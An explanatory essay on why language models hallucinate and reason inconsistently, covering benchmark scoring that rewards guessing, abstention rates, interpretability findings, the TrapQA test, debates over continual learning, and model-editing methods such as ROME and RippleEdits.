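Many hallucinations survive the training that follows pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, but it has no chance if it abstains. Under this scoring, abstaining is never the best policy, however uncertain the answer is.

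They propose that tests deduct points for wrong answers and state the rule in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *k* points, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*). Abstaining scores zero. Setting *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*) makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*. The table gives the expected score for answering at four levels of confidence.

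| Confidence in the answer | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 50%) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 75%) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model should abstain when its expected score for answering is negative. With 80% confidence, it should answer if a mistake loses three points but not if it loses nine. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) Some human exams also penalize wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Stating the penalty in the question matters because the right level of caution depends on it.

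Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. The researchers argue that adding a few specialised tests of hallucination won't help much while the tests that developers compete on still reward guessing.

OpenAI illustrates the problem with two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. Both would have scored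 higher by abstaining on every question, which would earn 0, although neither was told about a penalty.

The incentive is clear, but its effect on models is harder to establish. A test doesn't change a model's weights, so it can cause hallucinations only if developers choose training methods that raise the score. Kalai and colleagues offer no experiment that measures how much developers do this. Gpt-5-thinking-mini is some evidence that a developer can accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for far fewer errors. Separate experiments are needed to test whether training on a model's own mistakes can teach it to abstain.

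### How often models guess when they don't know

OpenAI suggests in *Introducing SimpleQA* that extra reasoning may help a model recognise when it doesn't know an answer. In its tests, the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

Newer and more capable models still vary a great deal in this respect. The blog Live in the Future reports 2026 results on AA-Omniscience, the company Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge. The test's hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, counted only over the questions it fails to get right. The rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models have since succeeded all three.

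GPT-5.5's 86% hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions it didn't get right. It answered 57% of all the questions correctly, gave false answers to about 37% and abstained on about 6%. By the same measure, the SimpleQA results above give a hallucination rate of 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The two tests use different questions, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but both show that answering more questions correctly and abstaining instead of guessing are separate abilities.

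Any such rate also depends on how obscure the questions are and whether the grader knows the right answers. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on his own biography, so he knew the right answers.

### A switch for familiar names

The theorems treat a model as a list of probabilities and don't describe what happens inside it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied the inside of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, and traced how these affect one another and the model's answer.

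The researchers found that the model declined to answer by default. When a user asked a question, features that led to "I can't answer" were active unless features for familiar people and things suppressed them. The name of the basketball player Michael Jordan triggered this suppression, so the model answered. The invented name Michael Batkin did not, so the model said it didn't know who he was. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model claimed Batkin played chess.

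A language model can hallucinate when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, one model named a well-known paper that he didn't write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the model's default refusal, but the model hadn't learned enough about his work to answer correctly.

This evidence is stronger than a correlation because the researchers changed the model's internal activity and its answer changed too. But it comes from one model, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If other models work similarly, a correction could help by supplying the missing fact or by making the model less likely to answer just because a name is familiar. Only the second change would also make it less likely to guess when asked about other people.

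### Facts that a model knows but doesn't use

A model may also have learned the fact and still give the wrong answer. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) designed a test called TrapQA to find such cases. Its main part has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, followed by a fact that rules one out. One of the paper's examples describes a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and asks whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein.

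The models had no access to web search. In the main condition, they saw only the two names and the description, so they had to recall the decisive fact. Hu and colleagues also asked about that fact separately for each scientist, to check whether the model knew it. In a control condition, they put both scientists' profiles in the prompt.

| Model and setting | Errors with names only | Errors with profiles supplied | Share of names-only errors where the model got both separate questions right |
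|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 2.5% | 0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 3.1% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 0% | 53% |

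In most settings, more than half of the errors occurred when the model had answered both separate questions correctly. Cases where it got both wrong never exceeded 5.5% of errors. Much of the problem was therefore that models failed to use facts they knew. More thinking helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot and GPT-5.2 a little, but made Gemini slightly worse.

These shares probably somewhat overestimate what the models knew, because a model can get a separate question right by luck. Gemini's low error rates also warrant caution, since Hu and colleagues used Gemini to write the questions. The models had to choose one of two scientists, so the test can't show whether they would have abstained if given the option.

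Hu and colleagues explain the errors by supposing that a prompt activates several possible paths to an answer, and that a path's weight depends on how often the association appeared in pretraining. A common association, such as relativity with Einstein, can then outweigh the "not" in the question. They prove that the model gives the wrong answer when the path to it is sufficiently more frequent than the path to the right one. But the proof assumes that the prompt itself favours neither answer, which comes close to assuming the result. They acknowledge that real prompts can shift the balance, and give a weaker version of the theorem that allows for this.

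The results also contradict the simplest form of this explanation, that models just prefer famous names. In every setting tested, the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 with high thinking, for example, was wrong on 8.2% of these questions and 13.5% of the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the harmful associations are more specific, linking a particular person with a particular award or institution. They may be right, but they couldn't count how often any association occurs in the training data because they had no access to it.

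The errors were also hard to spot from the model's own behaviour. Hu and colleagues tried methods that look for uncertainty or inconsistency in the answers of the smaller model Llama-3.1-8B. These methods scored between 0.53 and 0.58 at separating wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many of the wrong answers were confident, so the model would still have given them if it had abstained only when unsure.

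### Errors against a supplied text

Models sometimes contradict a text they are given, or add to it. Kalai and Vempala cite studies of translation and summarisation in which models added facts even when they were instructed to use only the source. Neither theorem about missing facts explains these errors. A second program, or the model itself, could in principle compare the output with the source and remove whatever the source doesn't support. Consistent with this, OpenAI reported at GPT-4's release that it had reduced such errors more than errors about the outside world.

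The control condition in TrapQA supports the same conclusion. With both profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors, and the error rate of DeepSeek without reasoning fell from 37.2% to 3.4%. These figures are close to a best case, because choosing between two short profiles is easier than summarising a long report without adding anything. They still suggest that connecting a model to a search engine or database reduces hallucinations because the model can answer from supplied text when it lacks a fact. However, a model that has learned to guess will still guess if the search finds nothing useful.

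Another part of TrapQA shows that models can answer wrongly even when the prompt contains the information they need. It has 500 questions about everyday choices in which the tempting option ignores a practical requirement. For example, someone wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there. Gemini got 3.6% of the questions wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek without reasoning 36.4%.

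Hu and colleagues count these errors as hallucinations, but the questions contain every fact needed to answer them, so the errors are equally failures of reasoning, like subtracting the five small kiwis.

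## Why might learning from mistakes close the gaps, and what must be true for it to work?

Someone who walked to a car wash would realize on arrival that they needed the car, and would be unlikely to make the same mistake twice. A language model can recommend walking to one user after another, because what happens in one conversation normally has no effect on the rest. On the view that learning from mistakes is the missing ability, people have fewer strange gaps than models because they have spent their lives finding and closing them.

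### The saxophone lesson

Patel (2025) made the case in a June essay on the website of his show, the Dwarkesh Podcast. He estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his own work. They rewrote automatic transcripts, picked clips to post online and drafted essays with him passage by passage. These are short tasks with text as input and output, so they should suit language models, but he rated the models five out of ten at them. It bothered him that they never got better. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things for themselves and thinking about what the audience liked, and he found no way to get the same improvement from a model.

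Patel compares this with teaching a child the saxophone. The child learns by blowing, listening to the sound and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sent each pupil away at the first mistake and gave the next pupil written notes on what went wrong. The notes would improve, but no pupil would learn to play, because none would get to practice. He thinks users are in this teacher's position, because they can only improve the instructions that each new session receives.

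The comparison to learning the saxophone from written notes fits some mistakes better than others. Those notes fail because playing an instrument is hard to put into words, but a model that gets the year a bridge opened wrong needs only a note with the right year. Much of what Patel wanted from his tools, such as a feel for which moment of an interview people will enjoy, is also harder to put into words than a date.

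Patel also saw models learn something and then lose it. When he writes an essay with a model, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs are bad, so he rewrites them and shows it his versions. Its suggestions then improve, but the next session starts from scratch. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, keeps long sessions going by replacing the earlier part with a summary. Patel found that afterward it would often undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

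Patel's essay is about why companies can't yet use models as employees. He doesn't discuss hallucinations, and the claim that a model would stop producing them if it learned on the job needs additional assumptions.

### Steps that people stop getting wrong

METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found that their success rates fell steeply as tasks got longer. In a 2025 online discussion of this research, the writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that this is what one would expect if every step has some fixed chance of going wrong and a single wrong step ruins the result. Success rates did not fall as steeply for the people who did the same tasks for comparison. A person may fail at a step early on, but then repeats it many times and "quickly approach[es] 100% success rates".

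Suppose a job repeats one step 100 times, the first attempt has a 5% chance of failing, and one failure spoils the job. If that chance stays at 5%, the job succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the chance instead halves after each attempt, the job succeeds about 90% of the time, and adding more steps hardly lowers that.

Gwern's explanation is that GPT-2, GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 all had frozen weights, while a person's brain changes during the task. Gwern expects that if models could update their weights as they worked, their success rates would fall more gradually as tasks got longer and would level off higher. Comparing people with models can't confirm this prediction, because they differ in many other ways.

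A METR researcher in the same discussion gave a reason for doubt, noting that OpenAI's o1 failed tasks by repeating an unsuccessful action about one-sixth as often as an older version of GPT-4. Both models had frozen weights, so better training before release must have made o1 better at using what had already happened in the session. Some problems that seem to require changing weights may therefore require better in-context learning instead.

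People who make this argument often also cite Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, because he names both problems together. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said current systems are "kind of frozen" after training, when they should keep learning from experience, and can't make coherent long-term plans (Asianet Newsable, 2026). He called their inconsistency probably one of the biggest issues, since a system that wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad can still get elementary mathematics wrong if the question is posed in a certain way. Sharma's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* also reports Hassabis's remark that human experts don't usually fail at simpler versions of problems in their own field.

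Hassabis presented these as separate gaps and did not say that continual learning would fix the inconsistency. A month earlier he had told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". There too he listed it alongside better memory, more efficient context windows and better long-term planning.

### The argument as a set of premises

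Neither Patel, Gwern nor Hassabis sets out the full argument that learning from individual mistakes would remove hallucinations and uneven reasoning. A version that does reach that conclusion needs at least six premises:

1. A model's mistakes fall into kinds that recur, so a lesson from one mistake is useful later.
2. The system can find out that it was wrong, and roughly what it should have done.
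3. The system keeps the lesson in later sessions.
4. The lesson also improves answers to related questions that nobody has corrected.
5. The lesson doesn't make the system worse at other things.
6. Ordinary use exposes enough of the mistakes, soon enough, that those left over are rare.

If all six conditions hold, a model that learns during use will in time make few mistakes of either kind. Patel and Gwern focus mainly on whether the model retains what it learns. Both assume that a model able to do this would also learn roughly as people do, which would meet most of the other conditions.

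Learning from a mistake helps less if the model would not have repeated it anyway, and it is questionable whether mistakes come in recurring kinds. A commenter on a later essay by Patel, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, observed that people learning calculus mostly fall into the same few traps, so a teacher can warn them in advance. But the same AI model makes different mistakes at different times, and nobody has a good account of when it will be reliable.

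Someone who meets these errors one at a time probably overestimates how scattered they are, because they have common causes. GPT-4's errors on ciphers leaned towards probable English, and many models made the same mistake of subtracting Oliver's small kiwis. But a correction usually shows only that one answer was wrong, so the model has to find the cause by itself.

How a correction could help with related questions also depends on the type of error. Correcting a model's mistake on one shift cipher could in principle teach it to decode the others, but correcting its mistake about one person's birthday can help with other people's birthdays only by making it more likely to abstain.

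### Continual learning or better learning

The question of whether frozen weights are the obstacle came up in the comments on Tsvi's *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue with Abram Demski on the online forum LessWrong. Demski had remarked that models' arithmetic ability seemed to cut off sharply at around eight digits, while human error rates rise slowly as the numbers get longer, though he said he had not tested this thoroughly. A commenter called Noosphere attributed such differences to frozen weights and the lack of long-term memory.

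Another participant asked why continual learning would help with that, since it seemed much like giving a model more training data, which had brought only modest progress. Noosphere answered with Gwern's passage about repeated steps. The participant replied that the improvement Gwern describes has little to do with "continual" and is more like "better learning", meaning better generalisation from fewer examples.

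Two imaginary systems show the distinction. One updates its weights after every conversation but needs a thousand examples to learn a lesson. The other has frozen weights that its developer retrains every month, but it learns each lesson from a single example. Only the first learns continually, yet the second would close its gaps much sooner. The reply therefore seems right about most of the errors that all users share. It is less convincing about mistakes that must be fixed the same day, because monthly retraining comes too late, or about details that exist only in one workplace, because the developer never receives them.

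Tsvi made a more general objection in the comments. People can learn from feedback because they already have machinery for forming and revising concepts, and Tsvi doubts that language models have it. Tsvi argues that people overlook this when they imagine how much more they could learn with feedback from the world than without it, and assume that a language model would gain as much. On this view, Patel's editors improved because of what they could do with each experience, and a model might learn much less from the same experiences.

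Demski accepted that models need far more data than people and do poorly on novel tasks, but he didn't think these limitations were fundamental. In his dialogue with Tsvi, he cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person encounters. With some design changes and repeated passes over the same text, these models reached the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. This shows that researchers can reduce the amount of data models need, though GPT-2's level is low, and learning a language from less text is different from learning a lesson from one mistake.

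The 2026 essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* supports the view that language models' weak point is how well they learn. For decades, research on continual learning concentrated on forgetting, which, according to the essay, has eased considerably as models have grown. The larger remaining problem is that earlier learning doesn't help later learning as much as it should. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, and the new concept may also deepen her understanding of the earlier ones. Language models have trained on a vast number of tasks, but they don't reliably learn a new field as easily as that training would suggest. This resembles Sutskever's complaint about generalisation, and it directly affects how much a model could learn from each correction.

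### A difference of degree

In a response posted below Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay but disagreed that reinforcement learning is unlike human learning. He guesses that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Sometimes a colleague tells them, and sometimes they judge the result themselves. Reinforcement learning on a model's own work could follow the same pattern.

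Greenblatt thinks models are currently worse than people at two parts of learning from mistakes. One is self-verification, the ability to tell whether one's own work was good. This has to be robust because training on a judgement can reinforce its errors. If a model wrongly approves of transcripts that read smoothly but drop a speaker's qualifications, training on its own approval will produce more such transcripts. The other is sample efficiency, or how much the model learns from each attempt. People often work out which of their actions caused a result, so they can learn a lot from one piece of feedback, which matters most when feedback is rare.

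He regards both shortfalls as matters of degree and thinks they are shrinking. He also expects developers to make up for poor sample efficiency in other ways, such as building many training environments, using more computing power where feedback is scarce, and teaching a skill once for use in every copy of a model. He thought simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's own podcast tasks, and that companies just hadn't offered this as an easy feature.

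In a later essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel explains why a difference of degree may still be decisive. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel argues that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that a working day contains perhaps a hundred such small tasks. People are useful because they can learn these tasks without a separate training process for each. A model could be trained for any one of them, but building a process for every task would not be worthwhile.

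Greenblatt and Patel both think developers can train away a particular weakness if they make the effort, but they disagree about how little effort it could eventually take. Greenblatt's stronger objection to the argument from mistakes was that, in his view, most useful tasks in mid-2025 had some other bottleneck, and models often failed because they were bad at acting independently or were confused. A better memory for past mistakes would not have been the first remedy for those failures.

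### Would the unevenness stay?

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on LessWrong, accepts that continual learning may arrive and be valuable, but he doubts that it would even out models' abilities. Like Sutskever, he traces the unevenness to the developers' choice of skills for RLVR. He says RLVR gives a model deep ability in those skills, while pretraining leaves it with shallow ability in almost everything else. If continual learning only lets a model adapt to a job at the shallow level, the model might learn a firm's customs and where everything is, but it would still have deep ability only in the skills developers had chosen. Its scores could rise on every task without narrowing the gap between its best and worst tasks.

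Nesov makes an exception for a system that runs RLVR on itself, finding its own weak skills and training them. Patel considered something similar in an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. A user would give general feedback, and the model would turn it into practice problems with checkable answers, perhaps with an environment to rehearse in. He thought this sounded really hard and wasn't sure it would work for different kinds of tasks. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, replied by suggesting a less elegant route. Developers would add a round of fine-tuning every week, and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data from real work, until better methods replaced this one.

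Nesov's distinction matters for judging any demonstration of continual learning. A chatbot that remembers its user's preferences for a year has shown that it can retain what it learns, but this is no evidence about whether it has become better at decoding rare ciphers. However, his description of pretraining as shallow is a judgement rather than a measurement, and some errors may need only shallow learning to fix. For example, a model doesn't need deep mathematical skill to know that a small kiwi still counts as a kiwi.

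There is also a case, set out in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *the next paradigm*, that models can learn on the job with frozen weights. Models may be only a millionth as sample-efficient as people during training, but developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. How well the model learns within a session is what matters to the user, and that has been improving. If it can keep learning in context over a job that lasts months, updating the weights may be unnecessary.

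This would answer Patel's original complaint about his editing tools if one session could last that long. It would do less to reduce hallucinations and uneven reasoning in general, because the next user would run into the same mistakes.

### A million kinds of mistake

Suppose that a model retains what it learns from corrections and that the updates do no harm. How much individual corrections would improve it then depends on how its mistakes are distributed, and a simple calculation shows how strongly. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real model.

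Suppose a released model makes a million kinds of mistakes, and the *i*-th most common kind makes up a share *p_i* of all its mistakes, with *p_i* proportional to 1/*i*. The second kind is then half as common as the first, and the hundredth is a hundredth as common. Word frequencies in English roughly follow this pattern. The most common kind accounts for about 7% of mistakes, and the 500,000th accounts for about one in seven million.

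A developer collects *n* of the model's mistakes at random and permanently fixes every kind that appears among them. A kind escapes if it is missing from all *n*, which has probability (1 − *p_i*)ⁿ. The expected share of the original mistakes that remains is therefore

*R*(*n*) = Σ *p_i*(1 − *p_i*)ⁿ.

With 100 mistakes collected, 78% remain. With 10,000 collected, 47% remain, and with a million, 15% remain. The table compares this with two other distributions, one in which every kind of mistake is equally common and one in which the frequencies fall much faster, in proportion to 1/*i*².

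| Mistakes collected | All kinds equally common | Frequency proportional to 1/*i* | Frequency proportional to 1/*i*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.99% remain | 78% remain | 7% remain |
| 10,000 | 99% remain | 47% remain | 0.7% remain |
| 1,000,000 | 37% remain | 15% remain | 0.07% remain |

People who expect corrections to close the gaps seem to have the last column in mind, where fixing a few famous failures, like the strawberry question, removes most of the errors. The column with equal frequencies is closer to the birthdays of obscure people, which are very numerous and each rarely asked about. Real mistakes are presumably a mixture of the two.

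In the middle column, each tenfold increase in the number of collected mistakes removes only about 16 percentage points more, until few are left. Collecting them more selectively helps, but not enough. Even if the developer knew which 10,000 kinds were the most common and fixed them all, the other 990,000 kinds, each of them rare, would still account for 32% of the original mistakes.

Transfer changes the result much more. In this model, if each correction fixes 100 neighbouring kinds of similar frequency instead of one, 10,000 collected mistakes leave about 15%, which is what a million would leave without transfer.

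That result depends a little on which kinds of mistake a correction reaches. If the million kinds fall at random into groups of 100, with common and rare kinds mixed, correcting 10,000 collected mistakes leaves about 27% of mistakes. The collection contains only about 5,300 different kinds because the common ones recur, but a kind missing from it still has about a 41% chance of sharing a group with one that is included. Transfer therefore helps a great deal even when each correction reaches a random mix of kinds.

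The calculation also shows how safe each update must be. Without transfer, going from 10,000 collected mistakes to a million means fixing about 212,000 more kinds of mistake. Together, those fixes remove 32 percentage points of the original mistakes, so the average fix removes about one and a half millionths of them. A fix that causes more new mistakes than that makes the model worse, and a tester would struggle to detect an effect that small. Transfer helps here too, because the developer needs fewer updates for the same gain.

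### Pooling what many copies learn

Copies of a model could learn from each other's mistakes, while people mostly have to make their own. Suppose one user runs into 100 mistakes a year, counting repeats, from among the million kinds. A model that learned only from her would still have 78% of its original mistakes after a year. If 10,000 such users contributed to the same model, it would have a million mistakes to learn from and would be down to 15% after a year, which would take 10,000 years with her alone.

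Patel thinks this advantage could be enormous. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he imagined copies doing different jobs throughout the economy and combining what they learned, so that one AI would in effect learn every job at once. But in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expected diminishing returns. Each of the first 1,000 copies working as consultants would learn a lot, and the next 1,000 would learn less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything important that all the others had missed, and he guesses that the gains might follow a power law in the number of copies. The column for 1/*i*² behaves like this, since a hundredfold increase in collected mistakes divides the remainder by ten, but the remainder falls more slowly in the column for 1/*i*.

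Pooling could also make up for poor sample efficiency. A comment on the December essay describes a group of AI systems that needs perhaps 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a skill but has tens of thousands of copies gathering it. With 10,000 copies working at human speed, the group would gather its data in a tenth of the time a person needs to gather hers. The commenter adds that this works only for skills that many copies can practise at once, so they couldn't learn to win a war this way.

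Pooling also helps less with mistakes that depend on local circumstances, because what a model learns about one laboratory's slides may be useless or misleading in another. To avoid these mistakes, the model needs to learn quickly from the few examples each place provides. Patel finds that models lack this ability, which the LessWrong commenter called better learning.

And a mistake can enter the pool only if somebody or something detects it. If users notice one mistake in a hundred, regardless of kind, a million mistakes yield only 10,000 usable ones, and 47% remain instead of 15%. More users can make up for that, but not for kinds of mistake that hardly anyone notices, such as a plausible but false birthday for a stranger, which the person who asked has no reason to doubt.

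## Does correcting one false fact also correct what follows from it?

Suppose a developer finds that a model has a fact wrong and changes the weights to correct it. The correction has near transfer only if the model also stops making the mistakes that follow from the false fact.

In the earlier example, the model had to learn that a bridge, here called Mill Bridge, opened in 1937 and not 1931. Five questions test how far that correction has reached:

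| Test | Question | Right answer after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | When did Mill Bridge open? | 1937 |
| Paraphrase | In what year did traffic first cross Mill Bridge? | 1937 |
| Reversed question | Which bridge in the town opened in 1937? | Mill Bridge |
| Consequence | How old was Mill Bridge in 1950? | 13 |
| Unrelated fact | When did the town's railway station open? | The same as before |

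A change to the weights can be too narrow or too broad. In Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023), Eric Mitchell, then a doctoral student, gives the example of teaching a model that Rishi Sunak is the British prime minister. If the change is too narrow, the model names Sunak only in reply to one particular wording, and if it is too broad, the model also names him as prime minister of India.

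### How ROME edits a fact

Model editing changes selected weights so that a model gives a new answer to a particular question. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a popular method for this, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

The researchers first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward module processes each token separately. The researchers gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal states. They then added random noise to the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely, and restored the recorded states one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back.

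Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward modules mattered much more there than attention did. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

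ROME treats part of such a module, a matrix *W*, as a lookup table. The matrix receives a key *k*, a list of numbers that represents the subject, and returns a value *Wk*, which represents what the model has stored about it. Correcting the date of Mill Bridge takes four steps:

1. Choose one middle layer.
2. Form the key *k\**. Run the model on "Mill Bridge" after each of 50 short random texts, and average the keys that reach *W* at the last token of the name.
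3. Find the value *v\** that makes the model continue "Mill Bridge opened in" with "1937". The search penalises values that change how the model continues "Mill Bridge is a".
4. Replace *W* with

*Ŵ* = *W* + (*v\** − *Wk\**)(*C*⁻¹*k\**)ᵀ / (*k\**ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k\**).

The matrix *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k\** gives exactly *v\**, so the table now returns the new value for Mill Bridge. For any other key *k*, the output changes by (*v\** − *Wk\**) × *s*(*k*), where

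*s*(*k*) = *k\**ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k* / *k\**ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k\**.

This factor is 1 for Mill Bridge itself and close to 0 for a key that has little in common with it. A paraphrase contains the same name, so it produces nearly the same key and retrieves the correction. The railway station has a different key, so its date should stay the same. A question about the length of Mill Bridge also uses the bridge's key and retrieves the altered value, so only the penalty in step 3 keeps the answer from changing. The reversed question contains 1937 but not Mill Bridge, so it probably doesn't retrieve the correction. Meng and colleagues confirm that edits work in one direction, and that changing both directions takes two edits.

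They tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 deliberately false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The first two columns of results below show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The last column shows how often the model still preferred the old answer for similar subjects for which it is true, such as other physicists.

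| GPT-2 XL | Same question | Paraphrase | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND, another editing method | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning made edits that were either too broad or too narrow, while ROME did well on all three tests. But the scoring is lenient, because an edit counts as a success if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model would output something else.

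The edited model also invented supporting details. After the researchers edited it to say that Curie's field was medicine, it wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit did affect other sentences, but by producing a hallucination. A true correction might lead to fewer invented details, since the model may already have learned true details that agree with it.

### Consequences of the fact

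*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether a model also updates the facts that follow from an edit, which CounterFact doesn't test. For example, if the footballer Lionel Messi moves to Inter Miami, the league he plays in changes, and the country he lives in may change too. The benchmark has several thousand edits with about 19 to 27 test questions each, generated from the public database Wikidata.

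Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the original question, and only test questions that relied on facts the model could state correctly before the edit. A failure therefore means that the model didn't connect the new fact with those facts, or that the edit damaged them. The table shows the results for ROME on GPT-2 XL, with examples based on an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling.

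| Test | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | The new sibling also has Prince as a sibling | 26.5% |
| Combining the edit with a fact about the new answer | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9% |
| Reaching the edit through another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% |
| Keeping other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is still the same person | 37.6% |

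The last row shows a serious side effect: after the edit, the model lost more than 60% of the other facts it had known about the same subject. When ROME edits a fact about Curie, it can leave facts about other physicists intact and still damage what else the model knows about Curie, which is expected when all questions about a subject share a key.

Across all models and editing methods, average accuracy on the full set of tests was between 38% and 66%. The averages include an easy test, in which the question uses another name for the same subject, and every method scored at least 86.8% on it. ROME worked better on larger models, but it did worse than the much simpler method of leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". The simpler method raised average accuracy by more than 10 percentage points on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights,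 and by 29 points on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA.

Those models date from 2019 to 2023, but later results are similar. *SUIT* (2025) reports RippleEdits scores for 100 edits to well-known subjects, which are hard because they have many consequences. After edits with AlphaEdit, a newer method, the model got 21% of the logical consequences right and 48% of the questions that combine the edit with a fact about the new answer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of test with MEMIT, a successor to ROME. On Qwen2.5, 99% of the edits worked on the original question, but the model got only 6% of the logical consequences right.

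In both papers, accuracy was exactly zero on questions that reach the edit through another subject. These results are suspiciously uniform, since GPT-2 XL got more than a third of such questions right in 2023, and they may partly reflect which questions passed the benchmark's filters. RippleEdits can also overstate accuracy. *PropMEND* (2025) found that the answers to 31.9% of RippleEdits questions about consequences appear word for word in the edited fact, so a model can get these right by copying.

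### The reversed question

Like ROME, ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model a fact in one direction without teaching it the reverse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne." Each set contained 30 facts, each worded in 30 ways, with the name and description always in the same order. The test questions used wordings the model had not seen.

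The largest GPT-3 model named the right person from a description 96.7% of the time when the description had come first in training. When the name had come first, its accuracy was 0%, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Changing the model size, adding more data and including extra examples of facts in both orders did not help.

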